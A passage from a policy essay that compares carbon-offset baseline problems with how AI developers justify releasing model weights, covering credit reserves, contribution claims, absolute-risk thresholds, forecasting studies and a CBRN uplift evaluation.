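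If a baseline is this hard to establish, it may be better to stop making claims that depend on one. Climate researchers disagree about whether to do so. Romm and colleagues conclude that the problems are probably impossible to fix for most popular types of offset, including forest protection, renewable energy and storing carbon in soil. They think a few types, such as capturing landfill gas and replacing smoky cooking stoves, could work with careful accounting. They want most offsets that don't remove carbon from the air to be phased out by 2035.

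Cabiyo and Field would instead treat over-crediting as a risk to insure against, much as registries already do for fires. They would still credit conservatively, but the registry would hold the uncertain credits in reserve, whereas under most current rules developers permanently lose a flat deduction. Suppose the best estimate for a project is 100,000 tonnes and the low end is 60,000. The registry issues 60,000 credits and keeps 40,000. If a better method later puts the figure at 80,000, the registry releases 20,000 of those credits and cancels the other 20,000. If the new figure is 50,000, it cancels all 40,000 and takes another 10,000 from a shared pool.

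The plan depends on registries adopting methods that reduce the number of credits, but most registries earn a fee on each credit. Cabiyo also works for Carbon Direct, a company that would benefit from a healthier offset market.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Cabiyo and Field accept that insurance can't cover errors that are large and nearly all in the same direction, and say that markets must fix those first. A reserve that holds 15% of credits can't replace the five in six that the 2024 analysis found doubtful. Romm and colleagues therefore have the stronger case on older forest and wind projects. If Verra's newer regional baselines remove most of the bias, a reserve might be able to cover the remaining errors.

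Insurance is even less suitable for AI, because Cabiyo and Field's plan relies on correcting the number of credits later. Their idea of starting with the cautious estimate does apply to staged release, but a developer that has published the weights has nothing left to hold back.

### Paying without cancelling

Romm and colleagues support a different way to fund climate projects, which they call a contribution claim. The buyer pays for the work but subtracts nothing from the emissions it reports. With an offset, a company that emits 100,000 tonnes and pays for a forest project credited with saving 10,000 would report 90,000. With a contribution claim, it would report 100,000 and say separately that it paid for the project. If the project achieved nothing, the company has wasted its money, but it hasn't used the project to justify any emissions.

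The drawback is that companies may pay less if they get less in return. One proposal would certify companies that tax their own emissions at a rate equal to the damage those emissions cause and give the money to good projects. Governments have adopted a version of the idea for the Paris Agreement's new market, which can issue units that count as contributions rather than offsets.

An AI developer could separate the comparison from the release decision in a similar way, though not exactly, because its low-risk claim is about its own model. It would still publish an estimate of how much its model adds to what rivals offer, which is useful to other developers and to defenders, but it wouldn't treat a small difference as sufficient reason to release. A wrong estimate would still mislead readers, but the release wouldn't have depended on it. The developer would then need some other test for deciding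 whether to release the model.

### Thresholds on absolute risk

The most obvious option is a threshold on absolute risk, like the red lines in DeepSeek's policy. The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one.

Placing a model in a zone takes a lot of judgement. The framework combines the same factors as DeepSeek's red lines, such as who might misuse the model, with how well society can withstand the harm. It doesn't set a separate test for each factor, so two careful developers could easily put the same model in different zones.

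Forecasts show how uncertain the total risk is. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, a mix of experts in virology or biosecurity and forecasters with strong records. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group in the Active Site trial would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

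The researchers also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the forecasters learned the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed. A limit of 0.5% would have been far above some of the original estimates and well below others.

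Even a perfect measurement of total risk wouldn't be enough to decide whether to allow a release. Suppose a government won't accept more than a 0.5% yearly chance of such an outbreak, and the true figure is already 0.6%. The total is over the limit whether or not the next developer publishes. The government still needs a baseline, an estimate of the risk without that release, to find out whether blocking it would help.

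Some policies that look absolute also contain a baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Amazon used on a model before release. Non-experts planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. They wrote some plans with the model and others with only a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which tool had been used. The 100-casualty threshold is fixed, but the framework defines a "material uplift" as an improvement over what people could do with public tools.

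The two kinds of standard led to different conclusions. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions across the different types of weapon, so a rule against such instructions could have blocked it in several areas. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons, the one area where the model would have broken a rule against material uplift. The participants wrote plans but didn't carry them out, so neither result shows how many attacks would have succeeded.

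A limit on capability is easier to apply than a limit on total risk. OpenAI came close to applying a capability limit when it compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a model it had already judged to be below its "High" level. A regulator could go further and bar the release of any model that, after fine-tuning, enables more than 20% of novices to complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Evaluators could apply this rule without a comparison group, and developers couldn't win approval by citing a rival's model. The rule would sometimes block a model whose release would add no risk because an equally capable one is already public.

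The regulator would still need a baseline to choose the 20%. That figure is alarming if 5% of novices succeed without AI, but much less so if 18% do. The advantage is that the regulator would estimate the baseline once, before any developer had a release that depended on it.
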